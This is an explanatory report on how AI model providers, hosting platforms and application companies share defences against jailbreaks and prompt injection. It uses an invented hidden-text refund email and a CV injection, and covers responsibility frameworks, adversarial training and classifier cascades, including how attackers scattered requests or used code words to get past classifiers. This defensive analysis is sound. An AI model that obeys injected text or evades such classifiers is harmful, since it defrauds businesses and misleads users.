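# How model providers and application companies divide and coordinate defences against attacks on AI models

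## The parties, the attacks and what each party can see

Many products that use artificial intelligence come from one company and run on another company's model. A *large language model*, a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce text in reply, is so expensive to build and run that few firms do it themselves. The rest rent one and build software around it. An attacker can target the model or the software around it, and the company that controls one often has no control over the other. The model's maker and the product's maker can each supply some defences that the other can't. Some attacks succeed because each firm assumed the other had dealt with them.

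### Who runs what

The *model provider* is the company that trains a model and offers it to others, usually through an API (application programming interface), which lets one company's software send requests to another's. OpenAI and Anthropic are model providers. The *application company* builds a product on another company's model. Some application companies reach the model through a *hosting platform*, a cloud service that runs the provider's model for them and may add its own filters. Amazon Bedrock, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), is a hosting platform. The application company often sells its product to a *business customer*, such as a shop or a bank. The *end user* is the person who writes to the product, and may not know that up to four companies handle the message.

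*From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) divides such a service into five layers, which help show who controls what. The lowest layer is the model itself, with its training data. The second is the serving software, which runs the model for many customers at once. The third is the interface, which checks who is calling, enforces rate limits and content policies, and counts usage for billing. When an application company calls a provider's public API, the provider runs all three.

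The fourth layer belongs to the application company. Its software assembles the *prompt*, the full text that the model receives. The prompt combines the company's standing instructions (the *system prompt*), the user's message, stored documents and tool results. If the model's replies can trigger further tool calls, so that it works through a task step by step, the product is an *agent*, and the software that runs it is the *harness*. The fifth layer is what the output leads to, whether an answer on a screen or an action in another system.

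The application company chooses the model, writes the instructions, connects the tools and can check the model's output, but it cannot change how the provider trained the model. The provider has little say in whether the application company connects the model to a page of opening hours or to a payment system. The business customer often has the final say on access, because it decides whether the product may access its order database.

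A hosting platform changes who runs and sees each part of the system. According to AWS's *Data protection*, as of April 2026, AWS copies the model provider's software into accounts that AWS owns. The provider has no access to those accounts, so it can't see the logs or the customers' prompts. The platform runs the serving software and the interface, and the provider's role largely ends once it delivers the model. Under AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, customers are responsible for what they and their end users put in, and AWS may run automated checks for breaches of its own terms and the model providers' terms. A responsibility matrix, a table that assigns every control to an organisation, separately records who is accountable for each defence.

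### The attacks

A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to produce what its provider trained it to refuse. For example, a model might refuse to write a rude limerick about a user's colleague but write it when the user asks for a scene from a play in which a character recites it.

*Prompt injection* is input that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of the application or its user. In the direct form, the attacker types the instructions to the model. For example, a visitor tells a shop's chat assistant to forget its instructions and talk like a pirate, and it does. *Indirect prompt injection* hides the instructions in content that the model reads during a task, such as an email, a web page or a tool's output. For example, a job applicant adds a line to his CV, in white text on a white background, asking for his juggling skills to be praised, and the recruiter's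 automatic summary praises them. The recruiter, who is the user here, used the tool normally and saw nothing unusual.

People can misuse another company's application without tricking the model. For example, a student might find that a shop's assistant is good at algebra and use it for a term's homework. The model works as its provider intended and nothing in the application breaks, but the shop or its supplier pays for the use. If someone made a harmful request instead, the provider would see a breach of its policies coming from the application company's account.

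These categories overlap. In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Natanzi and Tang (2026) treat jailbreaking as a possible subclass or goal of prompt injection, which also includes data theft, the misuse of tools and the exposure of hidden prompts. Asking who the attacker is helps more in dividing up the work of defence. Zhou and colleagues observe that researchers studying jailbreaks assume a malicious user and an honest provider, whereas those studying prompt injection assume a malicious third party and a harmless user. A jailbreak breaks rules that the provider wrote, while an injection breaks instructions that came from the application company or its user and that the provider may never have thought about.

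Prompt injection is hard to eliminate because of how models take in text. An application company wants its own instructions to outrank the user's message, and the user's message to outrank a stray web page. Zhou and colleagues note that nothing in current models enforces that order, because all three arrive in one sequence of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. Databases once had a similar weakness, which attackers exploited by typing database commands into web forms. Programmers dealt with it by sending the command and the data separately. Jason Soroko of the security firm Sectigo, quoted by the software security company ReversingLabs, says that no equivalent separation exists for a model's prompt, so every mitigation lowers the probability that an attack succeeds without bringing it to zero. To find out how low a provider can bring it, testers measure the attack success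 rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal.

Practitioners worry about prompt injection more than any other attack. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP, 2026), a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of software risks, put it first in its *Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, released in August. Prompt injection has held that place for three years running. For this edition, OWASP checked its experts' vote against real incidents for the first time. ReversingLabs reports that OWASP gathered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and that 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The vote counted for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter. But prompt injection would not have made the top ten on incidents alone, according to *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker,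 2026).

OWASP attributes the low count to defenders' efforts: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database." Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that OWASP calls this the "defense effect". The explanation is plausible, but the incident counts cannot confirm it. They would also be low if attackers rarely tried injection, if victims didn't report it, or if whoever filed a case recorded the stolen customer list but not the email that led to the theft. A public database of software vulnerabilities also seems unlikely to include an attack on one shop's support agent. Injection's first place in the ranking therefore rests mostly on practitioners' judgement.

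The evidence is firmer for *excessive agency*, which means giving a model more functions, permissions or independence than its task needs. It rose from sixth place to third, and according to Invicti, the vote and the incident data agree more clearly on this rise than on any other. Injection and excessive agency often contribute to the same incident, because the injection gets the model to attempt something and excessive agency lets the attempt succeed. Coker reports that OWASP advises assuming that attackers will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary, and restricting what the model may do and what its outputs may reach.

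### One malicious email

In an invented example, an online retailer of kitchen goods uses a support agent that an application company built on a hosted model. The agent reads customers' emails, looks up orders and can issue refunds of up to $200 without approval. The retailer's rule is to pay a refund only once the goods are back in its warehouse.

A customer who has bought a blender for $180, and is quite happy with it, writes to say that it arrived broken. Below his signature he adds a paragraph in white text. It claims to be a note from the warehouse, states that the blender has come back and passed inspection, and directs the support system to issue the refund at once. The email then passes through these points, at each of which somebody could stop it:

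1. The retailer's mail server receives the email. A spam filter could reject it, though a real customer writing from his usual address gives the filter little to go on.
2. The application company's software prepares the email for the model. It can strip out text that a human reader could not see, and a *guardrail*, a filter or rule outside the model's own training, can look for passages that read like instructions.
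3. The harness assembles the prompt. It can label the email as untrusted content and keep it apart from the system prompt, which helps but does not bind the model.
4. The request reaches the hosting platform, which may run a filter over it before the model does any work.
5. The model processes the prompt. If the provider's training holds, the model handles the white paragraph as something a customer wrote, and the reply asks him to send the blender back.
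6. If the training fails, the model returns a tool call, a structured request to refund $180. The platform or the provider could inspect this output, but a $180 refund on a $180 blender is just what the agent issues all day.
7. The harness receives the tool call. Ordinary program code can look in the warehouse records, find no blender and refuse, or it can hold the refund until a member of staff approves it.
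8. The retailer's payment system carries out the refund. It can apply its own limits, for instance on refunds per customer per month.

Five of these eight points lie with the application company or the retailer. Only the last two allow a check on a fact that the attacker cannot change by writing an email, such as whether the blender is in the warehouse. The provider's defence at point 5, however, protects every product on the model at once, including those whose makers never wrote the check at point 7. The $200 limit caps each refund but not the number of emails, so fifty successful copies of this one would cost the retailer $9,000.

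How much harm the email can do depends on the application. Natanzi and Tang write that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. If the retailer's agent could only draft replies for a clerk to send, the white paragraph would just produce a bad draft. Natanzi and Tang list several defences against attackers who control outside content: labelling content by origin, allowing only listed sources, filtering and isolating what enters the prompt, and *least privilege*, which means giving a system only the data, tools and permissions its task needs. An application company can apply all of these without changing the model.

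Each party might still leave the checks to the other. The application company may skip the warehouse check because it has heard that the model resists prompt injection well, while the provider may assume that anyone who connects a model to a payment system will check the payments. Neither assumption is foolish, but together they let the customer keep both the blender and the $180.

### What each party can see

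The two companies cannot settle this by each looking harder at its own part, since each lacks information that the other has.

| Party | Can see | Cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The model's training and tests; attacks across many customers, where the data terms allow | What a given agent can reach; whether a claim in a prompt is true |
| Hosting platform | Traffic to the models it runs, within its own retention rules | The model's training; the systems behind a customer's tools |
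| Application company | Its own prompts, data, tools, logs and users | The model's training; attacks on other companies' products |
| Business customer | Its orders, payments and complaints | How the model works; attacks on other businesses |
| End user | Their own messages and the replies | Nearly everything else, including text hidden in a document |

Suppose the blender customer sends his paragraph to forty shops whose agents come from forty application companies. Each company receives one strange email, which it may not notice. The provider may have all forty copies, which together reveal a campaign, but it cannot tell which of them led to a payment. It could learn from the tool description in the prompt that a refund tool exists, but not what the tool's limits are, because those are held in the retailer's payment system.

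What a provider can see also depends on the contract. Under zero data retention, OpenAI keeps no prompts or responses after it has processed a request, according to its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). OpenAI acknowledges there that some serious risks may show only across several interactions, while the safety systems compatible with zero retention judge each interaction alone. It was previewing a system, Private Safety Processing, to close that gap. Customers who take zero retention or modified abuse monitoring are also responsible for ensuring that their users follow OpenAI's policies, according to OpenAI's *Your data*.

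Bedrock has moved the other way, towards letting the model provider see more. AWS's *Data retention* describes a setting under which the platform may retain customers' data and share it with the model provider, and customers must accept it to use certain models. Under another setting, the platform keeps and shares nothing. The new terms start with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and AWS says nothing changes for earlier Claude models. Securosis' *AWS destroyed the value proposition for Bedrock* calls this a broken promise, because regulated firms had chosen Bedrock so that model providers would never see their data. Those firms can still refuse to share, but then they can't use the models that require it. Refusing could also make attacks harder to detect, because the data a bank least wants to share may be what would show the provider an attack in progress.

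Application companies can, with little effort, help a model provider tell their end users apart. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends, but does not require, that they send a *safety identifier* with each request. This is a scrambled form of the end user's name or email address that stays the same across requests. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the identifier lets OpenAI block a single end user without cutting off the rest of the organisation. This matters a good deal to an application company with many retailers on one account. The identifier works best against jailbreaks and misuse, where the user is the attacker. In an indirect injection, it may identify the wrong person. In the example of the juggler's CV, the recruiter would be the user on record and the juggler would not appear at all.

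## Deciding which party is accountable for which defence

Any of four organisations could stop the blender email, and each could reasonably hope that another will. The usual remedy is to name an *accountable party* for every control, meaning the one organisation that must answer for it, whoever carries it out. If the retailer is accountable for the refund limit, a contractor can program it into the payment system, but the retailer still has to explain why the limit was $200.

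Several organisations have published schemes for dividing responsibility for the controls. The schemes agree fairly well on who should limit what an agent can access, but much less on who is accountable when a model follows instructions in a stranger's email.

### One accountable party for each component

The main rule of the *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (Coalition for Secure AI, 2026) is that every component of a system should have exactly one accountable party. To identify the components, the framework divides a system into five layers and lists eight roles that organisations can play in them. The coalition is an industry group under OASIS Open, a standards body. Contributors included Cisco, IBM, Meta and Anthropic, according to the coalition's announcement (Coalition for Secure AI, 2026), so model providers helped to define their own duties.

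| Layer | What it covers | Roles | In the retailer's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI business and usage | Policies, legal duties, staff training | AI system users; AI system governance | Retailer |
| AI information | Data, its classification and who may use it | Data provider | Retailer |
| AI application | The product, its tools and its safety checks | Application developer; agentic platform and framework provider | Application company |
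| AI platform | Computers, model serving, access controls | AI platform provider; AI model serving; agentic platform and framework provider | Hosting platform |
| AI model provider | Training, testing and documenting the model | Model provider | Model provider |

One company can hold several roles. An application company that writes its own harness is both the application developer and the agentic platform provider.

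The Coalition for Secure AI illustrates the rule with a case close to the retailer's. An attacker uses prompt injection to get a customer-facing chatbot past its guardrails, and the chatbot gives out personal data from a connected database. Four parties answer for different parts of the failure:

- The model provider answers for how easily the base model gives in to injection, and for listing its known weaknesses in the *model card*, the document that describes a model.
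- The platform answers for keeping its customers' processes apart, which limits how far the damage can spread.
- The application developer answers for the guardrails, the checks on inputs and the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the personal data.
- The organisation that deployed the chatbot answers for classifying the data, deciding which data the chatbot could reach and having a procedure for incidents.

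This division lets the companies ask which layer's controls failed and who must repair them, instead of arguing about whose fault it was. Two of the duties need more work before anyone could rely on them. The developer's duty to control access overlaps with the deploying organisation's duty to decide on access, so each could blame the other if the chatbot could read a column of birth dates that nobody had thought about. The provider's accountability for the model's susceptibility to attack means little until the parties agree on what attack success rate, in a stated test, counts as failure, and the framework doesn't set one.

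### Who answers for each kind of prompt

The division also depends on how much of the system a customer buys ready-made. Under *infrastructure as a service* (IaaS), the customer rents computers and runs a model itself. Under *platform as a service* (PaaS), it builds its own application on a managed model, as application companies do on Bedrock. Under *software as a service* (SaaS), it buys a finished application such as ChatGPT. The Coalition for Secure AI adds a variant of PaaS for platforms on which customers build agents.

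An appendix to the framework lists who is responsible for each type of text in a prompt. The version below merges three agent rows with identical entries.

| Type of prompt | IaaS | PaaS | SaaS |
|---|---|---|---|
| User input | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| System prompt | Customer | Customer | Application developer |
| Retrieved documents | Customer | Shared | Application developer |
| Planning, tool-calling and multi-step prompts | Customer | Agentic provider | Application developer |
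| Built-in safety prompts | Model provider | Model provider | Model provider |

The retailer's system falls under both the PaaS and SaaS columns, because the application company is a PaaS customer of the hosting platform and the retailer is a SaaS customer of the application company. "Customer" therefore means the application company in the PaaS column and the retailer in the SaaS column. This doesn't matter for the system prompt, because the application company is responsible for it in both columns. But responsibility for retrieved documents is "shared" in the PaaS column and belongs to the application developer in the SaaS column.

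The blender email is even harder to classify. If it counts as a retrieved document, the application company is responsible for it, alone or with another party. If it counts as user input, the retailer is responsible under the SaaS column. The application company and the retailer should agree whether an email is a retrieved document or user input before they use the table.

### Where the framework departs from its own rule

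The framework summarises four operating models in a table with 20 cells, one for each of the five layers under each model. Every cell has one entry for the customer and one for the provider. The legend defines "provider-managed" as the provider owning and operating the layer, and "customer-owned" as the customer having full accountability, with no default controls from the provider.

All 20 provider entries read "provider-managed". In the same cells, seven customer entries read "customer-owned", eleven read "shared", and one reads "model evaluation", which the legend doesn't define. For a company that runs an open model on rented computers, every layer is marked both "provider-managed" and "customer-owned", so by the legend the provider operates everything and offers no controls for any of it.

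Read charitably, "provider-managed" covers only the part of a layer that the provider runs. The appendix supports this reading. On rented infrastructure, for example, it assigns the operating system, model serving and guardrails to the customer, and computing, storage and networking to the provider. Companies can use the appendix's descriptions in a contract, but they should leave out the summary.

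At a finer grain the rule holds up better. The Coalition for Secure AI also lists 17 individual components, such as "integration security", and each has exactly one accountable party. A layer that several parties share can therefore be harmless, provided that each component inside it has one owner. Some of the assignments still don't suit the retailer's case:

- For an application's safety systems, the developer is accountable and the end user or organisation is "responsible", which in such tables normally means doing the work. Taken literally, the retailer would program the guardrails and the application company would answer for them.
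- For content filtering, the model provider is accountable. On Bedrock, the provider may see none of the prompts, so the platform is better placed to answer for a filter that runs there.

Accountability is harder to assign for highly autonomous agents. The framework grades autonomy from level 0, where the system only supplies information, to level 5, where it makes decisions across several domains and people review them afterwards. At levels 2 and 3, a person approves the agent's plans or actively watches it work, and the application developer is accountable for its behaviour. At levels 4 and 5, the agentic provider "assumes shared accountability" with the developer. A separate table of evidence companies should collect also lists two accountable parties for three of the five layers.

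The retailer's agent is at level 4 if staff look only at exceptions, and a second company is then accountable for it along with the application company. If a clerk watched it work, it would be at level 3 and only the application company would be accountable. Accountability can therefore change whenever the clerk steps away, even if the software stays the same.

The parties can avoid this by dividing "the agent's behaviour" into smaller components. When one cell of a responsibility matrix names two parties, the row probably contains two controls. In its announcement, the Coalition for Secure AI divides accountability for an imagined agent that negotiates contracts with suppliers. The platform provider is accountable for the engine that coordinates the agent's steps, the application developer for the guardrails on what the agent may agree to, and the firm for its business rules and for deciding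 when a person steps in. If the retailer's application company used another firm's harness, the harness maker would be accountable for whether a configured limit holds, the application company for configuring it, and the retailer for the amount.

### How other schemes treat prompt injection

Microsoft's guidance on shared responsibility for AI uses three layers: the platform, the application and the usage. Whoever performs a task is generally responsible for its security. The platform needs a safety system that filters harmful inputs and outputs, including jailbreaks, and the application needs another that inspects the text sent to the model and interactions with plugins and data sources. Microsoft's training page *Describe the shared responsibility model* lists prompt injection among the risks that customers must address, through input validation, access controls and monitoring. It also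 states that customers remain accountable for their data, their users' identities and how they use the technology, whatever service they buy.

Microsoft's scheme treats the model as part of the platform. This works well when one company supplies both, but when different companies make and host the model, it doesn't give the retailer a separate party to ask about the model's training. The Coalition's framework addresses this with a fifth layer.

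The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026), released in June, is a checklist. It belongs to a larger matrix that, according to Bregkou (2026) in *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*, has 247 control objectives in 18 areas, with separate guidance for five roles. One control, AIS-15, concerns helping the model tell instructions from data. The Alliance assigns it to cloud providers, model providers, application providers and orchestration platform suppliers, which is every role except the customer. The application company is responsible for labelling user input and passing it on in standard templates.

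This makes sense as engineering, because each of the four can contribute something. But it does not settle accountability, since the blender email could pass through four companies with the same duty and still result in a refund. Under another control, STA-05, companies draw up their own matrix of owners and mark the boundary between the security of each component and the security of the whole. The Cloud Security Alliance thus supplies the list of controls and leaves the companies to decide who owns each one. Its guidance uses the abbreviation SSRM for both the shared security responsibility model and supply chain security risk management, and some of the advice under the first heading is really about vetting suppliers.

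Anthropic (2026) proposed a different set of layers in March, in a submission to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the government's standards institute. It names four things that determine what an agent can do:

- the model;
- the tools that the model can call;
- the harness;
- the environment, which sets the hard limits on files, networks and other systems.

The layers describe where a control operates, but they do not identify the company accountable for it. In the retailer's case, the application company builds or configures everything above the model.

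Anthropic argues that most security testing concentrates on the model, although the harness and the environment determine how much damage a successful attack does. It says a model that falls for an injection fails in the same way whether it is inside a tight sandbox or has broad file access and stored passwords, but the consequences differ. This is useful for checking a responsibility matrix, because a matrix can have a name in every row and still include no defence that would stop the refund once the model has been fooled.

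### What a contract has to add

The matrix assigns the warehouse check to the application company but sets no consequence if the company never builds it. The Coalition for Secure AI says its framework leaves consequences for failure to regulation, internal policy and contracts, and it advises companies to make sure their contracts cover consequence and remedy at each boundary between layers. For each row of the matrix, a contract has to set out a duty, a requirement to give notice and a remedy.

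A duty should be specific enough to test. If the contract says that "the harness refuses any refund for which the warehouse system shows no returned item", the retailer can test this before any loss occurs. A duty to provide "reasonable safeguards against prompt injection" is likely to lead to a dispute after the first loss. The contract can also specify the evidence each party must provide. The framework's minimum list includes test results from simulated attacks for a model provider, and an independent security audit and a summary of penetration tests for a platform.

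Each party also needs to tell the others when something they rely on changes or fails. A new model version may weaken the application company's defences, and the retailer can do as much harm by raising the refund limit from $200 to $2,000 just before a sale without telling anyone. The Cloud Security Alliance lists ten subjects that a service agreement must cover at a minimum, including the division of security duties, changes, logging, communication about incidents and the right to audit.

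Liability appears in the next control, on reviewing agreements every year, rather than among the ten. Under that control, application providers should check their "liability flow-through" provisions, which determine whether a company that has to compensate its customer can recover the money from its own supplier.

Suppose fifty copies of the blender email cost the retailer $9,000. The application company's contract with the retailer requires the company to repay losses from fraudulent refunds, but its contract with the model provider excludes losses caused by the model's output. The application company then bears the whole $9,000. That seems fair if the company left out the warehouse check, but less fair if the attack began to work only after an unannounced model update. A small application company will often have to accept a large provider's standard terms. It can then raise its price, buy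 insurance or persuade the retailer to accept a lower refund limit, but it should know about the gap between the two contracts before it signs.

Contracts between these companies don't bind the shopper. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable after its chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. According to the Coalition for Secure AI, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, but the tribunal rejected the argument and ordered it to pay $812.02. By the same reasoning, the retailer is responsible to its customers for what its chatbot tells them, and can't shift that responsibility to the software.

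The ruling did not address attacks, since the chatbot got the policy wrong on its own. It also did not settle what an airline could recover from a supplier, because the dispute was between a passenger and the airline. Courts elsewhere need not follow a Canadian small-claims decision. Still, the reasoning seems likely to matter when an attack harms an innocent person. If an injected email got the retailer's agent to send out other shoppers' home addresses, those shoppers would complain to the retailer.

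A customer who tricks the chatbot has a weaker case. The Coalition for Secure AI also cites a visitor who talked a car dealership's chatbot into agreeing to sell a Chevrolet Tahoe for $1. The Air Canada ruling does little to help that visitor, because the passenger in that case had relied honestly on what he read.

### Where the burden should fall

These schemes reflect a dispute over which companies should do most of the defensive work. Some people would assign most of it to application companies, because only they know what their agents can access. Others think that most application companies lack the expertise, and that upstream companies should therefore ship products with strong defences on by default.

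One argument for holding the application company accountable is that model-level defences are limited, according to Anthropic, because whether an action is consequential often depends on context that the model doesn't have. For example, a $180 refund for a blender should go through only once the blender is back in the warehouse, which the application company can check and the provider can't. A provider that tried to compensate for lacking this information would have to block anything resembling a suspicious payment, which would spoil the product for every company that had built a proper check.

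The application company chose to let its agent pay refunds. If the provider paid for the resulting losses, application companies would have less reason to be careful about what they connect to their agents.

Anthropic sells models, so it benefits from the view that the decisive controls lie elsewhere. But it builds its own agents too, and accepts that model developers have work to do on robustness. It also concedes that firms in regulated industries have no standard way to measure how serious prompt injection is for their particular use. This helps the other side's case, because those firms are supposed to judge the risk.

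The evidence about expertise comes from *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026). The IBM Research team attacked two proprietary agent products in 2025, with permission, and then asked the developers what protection they had relied on. The first product was an assistant that proposes fixes for reported software bugs. Its developers held that a user who tagged a bug report for the agent had consented to everything the agent then did. But an attacker could hide instructions in the report where the user would not see them. The developers also trusted a list of permitted commands, but some of those commands could run others. They relied on cloud monitoring too, which missed the attack because the agent's actions came from inside the company's own systems.

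The second product was a platform on which customers build agents. Its developers had imposed few restrictions because they assumed customers would add their own safeguards before putting an agent into service. The testers got from the platform's tools into the container that ran them, where they found security certificates and data left from earlier sessions. Here the upstream company had relied on its customers, who could not have repaired the platform's isolation from outside.

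Eykholt and colleagues conclude that agents can now be attacked in more ways than typical developers and users have the expertise to handle. They call for ready-made tools, such as hardened sandboxes that a developer can add with a simple API call. They address researchers, but model providers and platforms are well placed to provide such tools, because one good default protects every product built on it. That includes products from five-person firms, which are unlikely to read 247 control objectives. Two tests are too few to establish how common such weaknesses are, but both products came from organisations with formal reviews, and it would be surprising if smaller firms did much better.

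Microsoft responds to the same shortage of expertise by recommending that customers buy a more finished product, which it calls configuring before customizing. This is sensible advice for the retailer, though Microsoft sells finished products and benefits when customers follow it. The advice is little use to an application company, because its business is building those products.

The two sides are partly talking about different controls. A ready-made sandbox could have contained the attacks on both of IBM's test subjects. It would not stop the blender refund, because paying refunds is the agent's job, and no provider or platform can write the warehouse check. But a provider or platform that supplies a harness could ship it with every tool that moves money turned off until the application company has written a rule for that tool. The supplier would then be accountable for the default, and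 the application company for the rule.

These defaults have to be simple. Eykholt and colleagues also examined OpenClaw, an open-source assistant with permission lists at many levels, and found that the complicated rules for which list takes precedence made mistakes more likely. On this evidence, application companies should remain accountable for what their agents can reach, and their tool suppliers for making dangerous settings hard to choose by accident.

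### The retailer's completed table

The table below applies this division to the kitchen retailer. It assumes that the application company wrote its own harness. The last column gives something another party could ask to see.

| Defence | Accountable party | What others must do | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the model to resist injected instructions | Model provider | Nobody else can do this | Attack success rates for the current version |
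| Make the platform's filter work as its documentation describes | Hosting platform | Application company switches it on | Test results for the settings in use |
| Keep different customers' data and processes apart | Hosting platform | Application company keeps its passwords safe | Independent audit report |
| Strip hidden text from emails and label them as untrusted | Application company | Retailer sends all customer email through this step | A test email with white text |
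| Give the agent only the tools it needs | Application company | Retailer grants no wider access | List of tools and permissions |
| Decide which customer records the agent may read | Retailer | Application company enforces the decision | Signed list of data fields |
| Refuse a refund until the goods are back | Application company | Retailer keeps its warehouse records current | A test refund with no return |
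| Set limits per refund and per customer per month | Retailer | Application company reports unusual patterns | Settings in the payment system |
| Keep a log that links each email to its tool calls and refunds | Application company | Platform and retailer supply their own records | One refund, traced from start to finish |
| Answer to shoppers whom the agent has harmed | Retailer | Application company compensates the retailer where the contract requires it | Named contact and contract clause |

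The retailer and the application company will probably argue most about the refund check. The retailer owns the rule, the application company owns the code, and the warehouse supplies the records, which may be two days late. When they are late, the check will refuse refunds to honest customers, and someone on the support team will want to turn it off. The contract should name the person who may do that and the refund limit that applies until the check is back on.

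## What the model provider's defences achieve

In the retailer's table, the model provider is accountable for training the model to resist injected instructions and offers attack success rates as proof. These rates are easy to misread. Attacks on one defended model succeeded 2% of the time in one test and 79% in another, because the attackers in the second test kept improving their attempts.

Providers try to lower attack success rates by training the model on simulated attacks, teaching it to rank instructions by source, running classifiers while it works, and watching accounts for signs of an attack.

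### Training on simulated attacks

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, combine the first two methods. Their recipe has four steps:

1. **Label the sources.** The user's request goes into one type of message and outside text, such as an email, into another. The formatting software stops outside text from breaking out of its message. The label alone doesn't bind the model, so training has to teach it what the label means.
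2. **Build examples.** The researchers took 19,157 ordinary tasks and hid a second instruction in the data of each. They recorded a good reply, which does the original task, and a bad reply, which obeys the hidden instruction.
3. **Strengthen the attacks.** A second model proposes eight versions of the hidden instruction, the model in training answers them, and a third model scores how far each version succeeded. The best version goes into the next round. After 30 rounds, each example has been through 240 attempts.
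4. **Train the model.** The model learns to prefer the good reply even when the data contains the strongest attack found.

The name SecPO refers to the formula used in the last step. An earlier defence, Meta-SecAlign, used a standard method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO makes the good reply more likely and the bad one less likely, while holding the model close to an undefended copy of itself so that it doesn't forget how to do its job. SecPO changes what the copy reads:

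loss = −log σ( β log [π(good | attacked) / π₀(good | clean)] − β log [π(bad | attacked) / π₀(bad | clean)] )

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to a reply, and π₀ is the probability that the undefended copy gives to it. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how closely the model must stay to the copy. In DPO, both models receive the attacked data, which holds the model in training close to the copy's behaviour under attack, the very behaviour that training should remove. SecPO gives the copy clean data instead. For the blender email, the model would be compared with the copy's reply to the same email without the white paragraph.

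The full process took 18 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors for a small model with 8 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues then reused the finished attacks to train a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, in 7 hours on 8 processors. On the benchmark AgentDojo, an automated attacker had up to 800 attempts at each of 80 agent tasks. It succeeded on 65 tasks (81.3%) against the undefended model, 63 (78.8%) against Meta-SecAlign's version and 7 (8.8%) against SecPO's. The average score on six tests of ordinary ability barely changed, from 88.9% to 89.1%.

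These tests suit the method because the agent in them can identify which text to distrust and never needs to follow instructions in it. A support agent, however, has to act on some requests from strangers, because customers ask for refunds by email. The white paragraph also falsely claims that the blender is back in the warehouse, and a model could accept that claim even if it ignored the paragraph's instruction.

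Attacks that resemble the agent's real task are harder to resist. On another benchmark, DTaP, 7.6% of all attacks succeeded against SecPO's model, compared with 12.3% of the 481 attacks whose aim was close to the user's request. An injected refund request sent to a refund agent is more like those 481 attacks.

### Classifiers on inputs, outputs and activations

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's first system, which used two classifiers, programs that sorted text into harmful and harmless. One checked the user's prompt and the other checked the model's reply. Anthropic trained both on synthetic examples based on written rules about what to allow.

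*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two ways around it. Attackers could scatter a forbidden request through a long document and have the model reassemble it, or have the model answer in code words that looked harmless without the question. These attacks made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on a test of graduate-level science fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one such attack and 49% under another. But the size of the drop varied, so an attacker might find a method that weakens the model less.

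The replacement judges the reply together with the question, and saves money by examining most traffic only lightly:

1. As the model writes, a *linear probe* reads its *activations*, the numbers that the model computes internally for each token. The probe multiplies them by learned weights and adds them up to get a score. It averages the score over neighbouring tokens, so that one odd word doesn't stop a reply.
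2. If the score stays below a threshold, the reply continues. This happens with about 94.5% of traffic.
3. If the score crosses the threshold, a separate classifier, built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the whole exchange.
4. The system combines the two scores and blocks the exchange if the result is too high.

The probe adds very little computation because the model has already computed the activations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a mid-sized open model takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. An application company that only sends requests to an API can't build such a probe because it has no access to the activations.

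Anthropic paid people to attack four versions. It counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" any attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Version | Computing cost (first row = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading the exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
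| Cheap classifier first, then a better one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is large and convincing. The gain in robustness from the first version to the last is less certain because testers found so few vulnerabilities. At the first version's rate, they would find 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, and would find one or none by chance about 12% of the time. The versions also protected different models, and the bounties and questions changed between rounds.

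In about 1,700 hours of trying, the paid attackers found no jailbreak that made the last version answer all eight questions in half the detail an unprotected model gives. Experts working outside the bounty programme did find such jailbreaks for the third version, using automated tools.

The system covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so it doesn't protect the retailer's refunds. Anthropic also uses classifiers on inputs, outputs and activations to detect prompt injection, but the table's figures don't measure how well those classifiers work.

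A stricter classifier blocks more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin on cybersecurity for Claude Fable 5.1, knowing that it would block some benign uses, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). The next version, Fable 5.2, blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. When Fable blocks a cybersecurity or biology request, an older Claude model answers instead.

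Filters also make it harder to tell what a test result applies to. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards. A jailbreak rate for one therefore doesn't apply to the other.

### Monitoring accounts

Classifiers mostly judge one exchange at a time. A provider can also count how often an account triggers them, and then warn, restrict or suspend it. This works because finding a jailbreak usually takes many attempts, and few honest customers ask about subjects such as nerve agents that persistently. The one high-risk vulnerability in Anthropic's last version took 30 hours to find.

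Monitoring is much weaker against indirect prompt injection because the account on record isn't the attacker's. The blender customer's attempts arrive among thousands of ordinary emails, and he can write a new paragraph each time. If a contract forbids the provider from keeping prompts, the provider may have no history to examine.

### Reading the published rates

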